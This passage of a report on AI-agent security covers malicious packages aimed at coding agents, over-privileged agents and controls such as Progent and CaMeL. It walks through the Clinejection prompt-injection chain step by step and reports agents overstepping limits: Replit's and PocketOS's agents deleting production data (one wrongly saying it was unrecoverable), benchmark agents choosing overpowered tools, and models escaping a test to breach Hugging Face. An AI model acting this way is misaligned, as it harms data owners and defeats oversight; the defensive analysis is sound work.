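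The task was to attack a computer, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would publish a package without being asked.

### Packages written to attract agents

An attack doesn't require a model to invent a package name. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, many of them for cryptocurrency developers.

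The group's bait packages did something useful and contained no malicious code, but each depended on a second package that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of these second packages in October 2025, the attackers uploaded its code under a new name the same day and changed the bait to use it, so the bait kept its history and reputation.

Each package also had boastful documentation about how well it did its job. Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote this documentation for coding agents, which look for packages whose descriptions fit their task. Attackers can test a description on the same models the agents use before publishing it.

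On February 28, 2026, a developer's commit (a recorded change to the code) added one of the bait packages to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had written that the package had a function it needed.

The co-author label is good evidence that Claude helped with the commit, but the developer may have asked for that package. Pezo says the campaign fooled agents more often than people but gives no numbers for either. The documentation may be boastful simply because the attackers used language models to write much of their material. One package still contained a model-written question about whether to disguise the documentation too.

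A three-day cooldown wouldn't have helped the developer of openpaw-graveyard, because malicious versions of the second package had been on npm since October. ReversingLabs had been detecting them for months, so checking the package against its malware data before installing it could have stopped the attack.

### Old and vulnerable versions

Agents can also choose a vulnerable version of a genuine package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

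The agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while the humans' changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two groups may have been doing different work. Human proposals averaged almost ten dependency changes each and agent proposals fewer than two, so the human group may include more large maintenance updates.

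Newer models still write outdated package versions from memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, Opus wrote an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but it lacks any fixes released since.

Both models wrote outdated versions in all 30 runs involving GitHub build scripts, where no installation command looks up the current version. Neither did so for npm or PyPI packages, mostly because the models used commands that fetch the latest release.

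### Which checks work before installation?

| Control | Invented name that nobody has registered | Invented name that an attacker has registered | PromptMink bait | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the package exists | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Check age, spelling, source and known flaws | Stops it | May stop it while the package is new | May miss it | Stops it |
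| Approved-package list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless a reviewer approves it | Stops it if the list covers versions |
| Reserved name | Prevents the attack | Comes too late | No effect | No effect |

Checking that a package exists is useful but easy to defeat. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the suspicious names that locally run models produced already belonged to packages on PyPI, often low-quality imitations of well-known projects.

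Bagmar and Saraf wrote a broader check that runs before each pip install command and can block it. It looks at the package's name, age and source, and searches a database of known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of 11 planted problems and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the same problems they had designed it to catch, so it would probably do worse against new attacks. It also misses installations that don't name the package on the command line.

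YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks a project's list of dependencies each time an agent tries to change it. If a package doesn't exist or the version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and returns a message listing what to fix. When the version was outdated, agents running Opus then switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 cases, and agents running DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, because the message mentioned versions newer than the model's training data.

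Requiring the latest release conflicts with a dependency cooldown. In March, while the newest LiteLLM release was malicious, YUL would have rejected an exact requirement for the previous, clean version and recommended the malicious one. A safer check would require the newest version that has passed the company's waiting period, with an exception for security fixes.

Both tools work outside the model, which makes them more dependable than instructions. When Bagmar and Saraf told agents to check where packages came from, the agents caught more unknown servers but still installed every vulnerable version. Giving a model information from the package registry is also unreliable. When Djire and colleagues tested this on eight small models in four programming languages, it reduced invented package names in only 18 of the 32 model-language combinations.

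### Approved lists and reserved names

An approved-package list can block a malicious package even if nobody has recognized it as malicious. A company can enforce the list with the kind of internal mirror described earlier, as long as the agent can't reach other registries. The approval also has to cover indirect dependencies, because PromptMink's bait packages looked harmless on their own.

The main drawback of requiring approval is the time someone spends reviewing requests. This may be manageable. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 proposed code changes, or about 350. Agents that start projects from scratch would need approval more often. Reviewers also need more than the package name that npx displays. A useful request would include the package's age, publisher and dependencies,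 and where the agent found the name.

Registries can reserve some invented names so that nobody else can register them. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list of shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket. PyPI's existing rules blocked many of the names but left 41 open to registration, and Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

Registries could reserve the invented package names that several models share with little effort, but they can't reserve every name a model might invent. Spracklen and colleagues alone found more than 205,000 invented names. Registries should also label reserved names clearly so that automated audits don't treat a placeholder as a recognized package, as happened with react-codeshift.

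Publishing lists of such names could help attackers as well as defenders. Churilov's list was accidentally public for six months, and people registered about 1% of the names on it, the same share as for unpublished names. However, the comparison was too small to detect an increase unless the share reached about 10%.

### Separate permission to install and to publish

An agent should install packages in a sandbox that holds no credentials. The developer can then review each package before the agent uses it in an environment with access to real data. Running software where credentials are present can expose them, as happened when the security company's scanner exposed its login details.

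Few coding tasks require an agent to publish a package. Developers can leave publishing tokens out of the agent's environment and have a separate build process release new versions after a person approves them. The network also has to block account registration and uploads, because an agent can open its own PyPI account, as Claude Mythos 5 did. A read-only internal mirror makes this easier, because the agent can get the packages it needs without connecting to the public registry.

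## Why do agents hold more access than they need, and how is it misused?

Companies often give agents more access than they need because broad access takes less work to set up. An agent with too little access also fails visibly on the first day, while one with too much works normally until something goes wrong.

Harm from excess access may come from the agent's own mistake or from an outsider who steers the agent with planted text. Someone who steals the agent's credentials can also use them without going through the agent.

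### Where the excess access comes from

The developers of an ordinary program know which database tables it reads because they wrote the queries, but the developers of an agent usually can't list the tasks that users will give it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the flexibility that makes agents valuable tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials from the start. For example, the support assistant from the first section might occasionally have to correct a delivery address. If its developers let it edit customer records for that reason, it can also edit them while answering every other email.

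Companies made a similar compromise for employees long before agents existed. Strict least privilege would give people new rights for each task, but nobody could update accounts that often, so companies assigned rights by job role, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains. An agent that takes over one part of a job can easily end up with the rights for all of it.

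Many agents don't have their own account. When a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal, the operating system normally treats the agent's commands as the developer's, so the agent can read the developer's files, including saved cloud logins. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an analysis of five incidents, adds that online services can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. MCP servers on the user's machine also run with the user's access. Phones make apps ask for permission to use protected resources, but these servers typically run with few restrictions, according to *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025).

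Other agents serve many people through one shared account, which needs enough access for its most privileged user. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that create the same problem by accident, because they reuse an existing authorization without checking who is calling. If a manager has logged in to such a server, a request from someone else's agent could run with the manager's rights.

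Coarse permissions make it hard for even careful users to limit an agent's access. GitHub's official MCP server offered more than 90 tools in late 2025, including ones that delete files and the logs of automated jobs, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Most programs that connect agents to such servers had no easy way to turn off the dangerous tools, and almost all enabled new tools automatically when a server's publisher added them. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate because developers request more for new features but don't give any up when they retire old ones.

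An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as keys in environment variables, scripts and configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked. Anyone could have copied those secrets, but an agent on a developer's computer can also read files that the developer never published.

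### How much of the access is unnecessary?

Excess permissions were common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that people and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These percentages don't measure danger, because an unused permission may only allow someone to read a harmless setting.

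Excess access persists because most of the people and programs that have it never use it. Agents may use it, because they may try any tool that could finish a task, while an employee who can't complete a form rarely looks for an administrator's login to get around it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools could complete each task, but three of them had far more power than necessary. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. Three tools made the change through the normal personnel process, with its checks and audit log. The others bypassed that process, for example by writing directly to the database or by using master credentials to update every company directory.

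The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a violation when the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 tasks after trying two. An outage in a real system could have the same effect.

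The rates are a poor guide to agents in daily use, since few companies offer an agent three unnecessarily powerful tools for every task. The best models did much better than the small ones, so the problem may shrink as companies replace older models. However, the benchmark doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

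*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with eight models, adding a note to each tool's description that rated its power from 1 to 10. The ratings reduced the violations by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times had no such effect. Agents therefore seem to choose powerful tools partly because they don't recognize that the tools are powerful. On most models, though, the ratings mainly delayed the problem. The agents tried all the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway.

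Skills can also lead an agent to do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It counted an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorize it or if the task could succeed without it. Its software looked for suspicious actions in each skill, generated requests that would trigger them, then ran the skill with and without each action and compared the results.

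The software found excessive actions in 6,590 skills (9.6%). These actions came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498, with some skills in both groups. One skill was supposed to chart the user's hours of focused work from records on the computer. It also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect network settings and the user's command history to send out as well.

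The researchers checked 300 of the 6,590 flagged skills by hand and confirmed about 94%. In a separate test, the software wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless skills. If it had made errors at that rate in the main scan, more than half of the 6,590 would be false alarms, so the harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than most.

*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which require credentials. About 53% use fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often work until someone cancels them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password.

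*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports similar results for servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Of the 414 servers it audited, 380 lacked OAuth. Across a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no credential. The count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may not work as advertised or may run in a sandbox.

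A server that lacks OAuth doesn't necessarily have too much access, and using OAuth doesn't prevent excessive access. The attackers in the Salesloft Drift breach, described below, stole OAuth tokens that gave them access to a lot of data.

### A coding agent deletes live data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, who was using the agent to build an application. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it himself. SaaStr attributes the wrong advice partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's instructions on backups.

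The agent was doing development work, so it didn't need to change live data. If it had only had access to a separate test database, it would have destroyed test records that the developer could replace. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

A later deletion at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies, did more damage because the recent backups disappeared too. Founder Jer Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

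According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume contained both the live database and the recent backups. The agent used a token it had found, which allowed more than PocketOS had realized.

Railway deleted everything in response to a single request. Its interface didn't ask for confirmation, and the token wasn't limited to one environment, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data from copies stored elsewhere. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

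Part of this story comes from the agent's own explanation, which Crane calls a confession. The Verge advises readers to treat that part with caution, which is sensible because a model can give a plausible reason for an action that had a different cause. But the deletion succeeded, which shows that the token gave the agent too much access, whether or not its explanation is accurate.

The token gave the agent permission to delete production storage, which it didn't need. If the token had covered only a test environment, Railway would have refused the deletion request, and the agent's credential problem would have remained unsolved. Even with the broader token, PocketOS would have lost only the changes made since its last backup if it had kept recent backups that the token couldn't delete.

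### From an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added another agent to their GitHub repository to answer new issues, which are users' public bug reports and feature requests. The new agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and ran automatically whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue.

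The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could use this agent to publish a malicious version of Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package.
2. The framework inserts the title into the model's prompt. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code before the model can inspect it.
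3. The code fills the repository's build cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the code replaces them with altered copies of Cline's dependencies.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another job loads those dependencies to publish the nightly test version of Cline. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds the publishing tokens, and copies them.
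5. The attacker uses a token to publish a release under Cline's name.

Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his code every time. The third step had become easier in November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess cache entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 gigabytes, rather than once a day.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and sent several more messages without a useful reply. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the issue-answering agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Saoud Rizwan (2026) explains in Cline's *Post-mortem* that the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

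The next day, someone wrote to Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of them. But on February 17, someone used an npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The Cline CLI 2.3.0 release contained one change, a script that installed the agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so users got an agent they hadn't requested but no malware. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to an estimate by StepSecurity in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

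The attacker probably got the token through the route Khan described, though the public evidence is circumstantial. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly jobs failed in a way that matches the traces left by Khan's cache-poisoning tool. Khan considered the issue-answering agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced the flaw and then used the same method against Cline.

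Several parts of Cline's system had more access than their tasks required:

| Part of the system | Access it had | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-answering agent | Shell commands, file changes and web requests | Reading code and replying to issues |
| Job that ran the agent | The same cache as the release job | No shared cache |
| Nightly release job | Tokens that could publish the main version | Tokens for a separate test version |

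Shell access was the agent's most important excess permission. Rizwan writes that it was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Without the shell, a planted issue title might have caused a misleading reply or a wrong label, but the attacker couldn't have installed the package that led to the cache.

Cline's developers limited the job's GitHub token to reading the code and writing to issues, so it couldn't change the code. Cline found no unauthorized changes to its source. But GitHub lets every job on a repository's main branch use the same cache, so the limited token didn't stop an attacker from reaching the release job.

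Separate publishing rights would have confined a malicious release to people who use the nightly version. Cline would have needed a second publisher account for this, because the two stores for its editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension. The stolen tokens could have caused much more harm than they did, since many users' editors install new versions of the extension automatically, but Cline had replaced the tokens for both stores by the time of the attack.

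Other projects can make the same mistake. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 ready-made components that developers use to add AI to automated GitHub jobs. It also describes a variant in which an ordinary script later in the job uses the agent's output unsafely, so an attacker could do harm through that script even if the agent itself has no shell access.

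### Tokens stolen from a sales chatbot

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection, which let it use the company's Salesforce account without a password.

Attackers were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. The attackers had written a program to automate the data theft.

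*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers queried companies' Salesforce data. They first counted a company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards, they searched the data for passwords and for keys to services such as Amazon's cloud. Support cases are a useful source of these because people sometimes include login details when they ask for help.

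The tokens were valid, so the attackers didn't need to deceive the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce, and better protection against prompt injection would not have stopped them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, twelve days after the data theft began. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On August 28, Google warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

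Drift didn't need permission to read support cases and user lists in bulk. A sales chatbot has to look up a visitor's company and save new contacts. Some companies may also have used Drift for customer support, but a chatbot helping one visitor doesn't need thousands of other people's cases. With narrower tokens, the attackers could still have copied sales contacts, which they might have used for fraud. They would not have obtained the passwords and keys in the support cases, and Google believes credentials were their main target.

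The same breach also shows how a narrow token can limit damage. On August 9, the attackers used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in Google Workspace. Each token worked only for an email account that someone had connected to Drift, so the attackers reached a very small number of accounts and couldn't open mail belonging to the account holders' colleagues.

Exposed credentials also helped AI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that its models escaped from the test environment during a hacking test and went looking for the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its data-processing machines. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When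 the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intruder relied mostly on those credentials after the initial break-in. A machine that processes strangers' datasets shouldn't be able to obtain credentials for other clusters. Without them, the damage might have stopped at that machine and its data, although the models also exploited previously unknown software flaws and could have found another route.

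## Which access controls work when a model chooses the actions?

The damage at PocketOS, at Cline and among Drift's customers depended on access that the agent's job didn't require. A company can limit access through the account an agent uses, a check on each tool call, and the environment where its commands run. It can also have a person approve the riskiest actions.

Ordinary software has to enforce access limits, because planted text may already have influenced the model. Agent frameworks leave much of this enforcement to developers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

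### An account for the agent

An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than the employee who uses the agent. The company can disable that account without locking the employee out, and can tell from its logs whether the agent or the employee deleted a record.

An agent that serves many people also has to prove whom it is working for. With OAuth, it can do so without anyone's password:

1. The agent sends the user to a login page run by an authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
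2. The user logs in there and approves the scopes.
3. The authorization server gives the agent a token that carries those scopes and normally expires.
4. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks it before acting.

A scope such as "files:read" usually covers a type of operation, not a particular record, so a token for reading mail typically gives access to every message in the mailbox.

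Agents often reach a service through another program, such as an MCP server that queries a database. If the agent's token also worked at the database, anyone who took over the MCP server could use the token to access the database. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets the MCP server exchange the agent's token for a new one that works only at the database. The new token can expire within minutes and identify both the agent and the employee using it, so the database can check the rights of both.

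### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current version of MCP took effect on July 28, 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of its development kits had passed 400 million. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, which helps explain why so many of the public servers in the previous section lacked OAuth. A remote server that does support it should work as follows:

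1. The agent's client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, says where to find its authorization server, and should list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The user logs in through a browser and approves the scopes.
3. The client receives a token for that one server, which must reject tokens issued for any other.
4. If a later call needs another scope, the server names it and the client can ask the user for it.

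The third step stops a dishonest server from using an agent's token elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the agent's token to the services behind it. The server has to get a separate token for those services, for example by token exchange.

The rules still allow an agent to collect more access than it needs. If a server doesn't list the scopes for a request, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. When a client asks for a new scope, it should also ask again for the earlier ones to keep them, so a long-running agent's access can keep growing. Developers can avoid this by starting each task with a new token.

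The OAuth rules don't cover local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine. Those servers should take their credentials from the environment, where the malware in LiteLLM also looked for credentials.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies established OAuth practice and doesn't require a new way of managing identities. That helps companies that already manage identities this way. The MCP blog describes an extension that lets a company grant access to MCP servers centrally, so employees don't have to approve each one. But OAuth's designers could assume that an application's code determined how it used a token. When a model chooses the calls, a valid token doesn't show whether an employee's request or a stranger's email prompted a call.

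### The user, the agent and the task

OAuth can limit what the user and the agent may do in general, but the current task should limit them further. A system should allow an action only if the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's rights all permit it. Suppose that both support employees and their managers use the support assistant, and an employee asks it to answer a customer who wants a refund:

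| Action the model requests | Employee's rights | Assistant's rights | Task's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's latest order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read another customer's address | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Approve a refund that needs a manager | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Delete the order | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

The second row is the planted request from the first section, which only the task's limit stops.

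That limit has to come from something the email's sender can't control. The developers could have ordinary code identify the sender, find the matching customer number and restrict the database tool to that customer's records. The model could then retrieve the latest order but not choose whose. The code would first have to check that the sender's address isn't forged. A customer who writes from a new address would have to wait for an employee to help.

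*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limiting the data a tool returns and the authority an agent passes to its sub-agents. For example, a tool that looks up delivery dates doesn't need to return payment details. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets the maximum rights for a task before the agent reads any files, so text planted in a file can't raise that maximum. Sub-agents can receive only part of those rights.

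### Checking every tool call

The support assistant has a narrow job, so its developers can write the task's limits in advance, but a general-purpose agent gets a different job with each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for each task, specifying which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows.

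In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to find that email, which asks it to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to that account. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the forwarding.

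The planted text could also persuade the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one mathematically and applies it automatically only if it allows no calls that the old set blocked. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. In the tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with instructions planted in the tool results. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when set to approve every expansion of the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report that the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks without attacks, compared with 79.4% before Progent was added.

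Yu and colleagues got weaker results when they ran Progent on the 16 banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 remaining successful attacks involved requests to pay a bill, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user hadn't said which account to pay, so the generated rules couldn't restrict the payment to that account.

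Yu and colleagues compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS, which turns a company's written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. With NOMOS, no attack achieved its goal on the banking tasks, and the agent completed 70.8% of them when there was no attack. The figure for Progent was 62.5%, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. NOMOS also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

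Automatically written rules need testing before use. In one case, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the tools for authenticating the user. NOMOS's automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline.

A check on the final action is more dependable than telling the agent to take precautions first. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks that required a safeguard, such as scanning a report before uploading it, and then made the safeguard fail. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent carried on without the safeguard. An attacker could exploit this by overloading the scanner, without planting any text.

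In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had software confirm the safeguard immediately before the upload or other sensitive action. They saw no loss of protection in the 576 runs with this check and 97 losses in the 288 runs without it.

### Tracking where a value came from

With Progent, the model that chooses the actions still reads hostile text. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, keeps such text away from that model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL uses one model to plan the work from the user's request alone and another, which has no tools, to process untrusted content. The plan is a program, and a custom interpreter runs it, recording where every value came from and checking a policy before each tool call.

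In the support email example, the program might fetch the newest message, look up the sender's order and reply to the sender. The planted sentence reaches only the model without tools, so it can't add another customer lookup to the program. That model might still return a false address, but the interpreter tracks that the address came from the email, and the policy can forbid using it as a recipient.

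This protection makes it hard to carry out requests such as "do what Alice's email says", because the planning model can't read the email. CaMeL's designers reported that agents completed 77% of tasks in their main test with it and 84% without it. Yu and colleagues put the loss at 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. *Kairos* (2026) puts CaMeL's reported token use at about 2.7 to 2.8 times that of an ordinary agent.

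The number of tasks an agent can still complete depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. An agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under a policy that refused important actions once the agent had read untrusted content, and 62.5% under a policy that still allowed some of those actions if their arguments came from acceptable sources.

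Small models do much worse at writing their own protection. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested several systems on 15 open models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. The averages were:

| Control | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
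| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent's rules let at least one attack through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but the models often wrote programs that didn't run. One model did so in up to 68% of attempts.

CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, makes the model commit to every action that changes something before reading any tool results. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's request, so CapLite doesn't rely on a model to write the rules. If one of these is missing from the request, CapLite asks the user, which counted as a failure in the test. It would have to ask about nearly every support email, because a request like "answer the newest message" doesn't name a recipient.

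### How much access do these checks leave open?

A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that a control works, because the model may have ignored the planted text without the control. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 attacks without any added protection. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, and 18 attacks in 609 test cases got past its checks. Four of them succeeded because the policy lacked a necessary rule.

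Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, asked each control whether it would allow thousands of calls that the AgentDojo tasks didn't need. They gave each unneeded call *c* a weight *w*(*c*) of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether someone could undo it and whether it affected other people or money. Their measure of excess access is

leakage = (sum of *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls that the control allows) / (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls).

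In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 writes the rules or judges the calls. Auto mode is a Claude Code setting in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to block each action.

| Control | Leakage | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% and 89.0% |
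| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% and 64.9% |
| Exact calls from the benchmark's answer key | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

Progent and CaMeL are too close to rank. Progent's leakage falls to 3.4% if each call is counted at every point where the agent could make it, because Progent tightens its rules as a task proceeds. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the rest came from the researchers' rules. The researchers also had to give Claude Code special instructions to make it attempt the test calls, so Auto mode's result may not match everyday use.

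The access controls Progent and CaMeL behaved differently on a banking task in which the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice. The correct new amount is 1,200. Progent allowed 1,200 but would also have allowed 0.01. CaMeL refused both amounts, presumably because the amount came from a file that an attacker could have altered.

A simple list of allowed tools is still useful. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that when a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started, only 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed as many tasks as before. When the attacker needs the same tool as the user, as in the rent task, a list can't help, and a rule about the tool's arguments is needed.

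### Sandboxes, network limits and credential brokers

A check on tool calls may miss some of what a call does. If the tool is a shell, the check covers only the text of the command, which may run a script whose actions don't appear in that text. A sandbox applies its limits when a program opens a file or contacts another computer, so it also covers actions hidden inside a script. However, it has less information about an action's purpose. For example, it might detect a connection to the mail server but not which customer the message is for.

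*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tests how these controls work together by giving a coding agent small tasks, some of which require it to upload a report to an approved service. The attacks use planted text containing instructions to, for example, send a secret or change a protected file.

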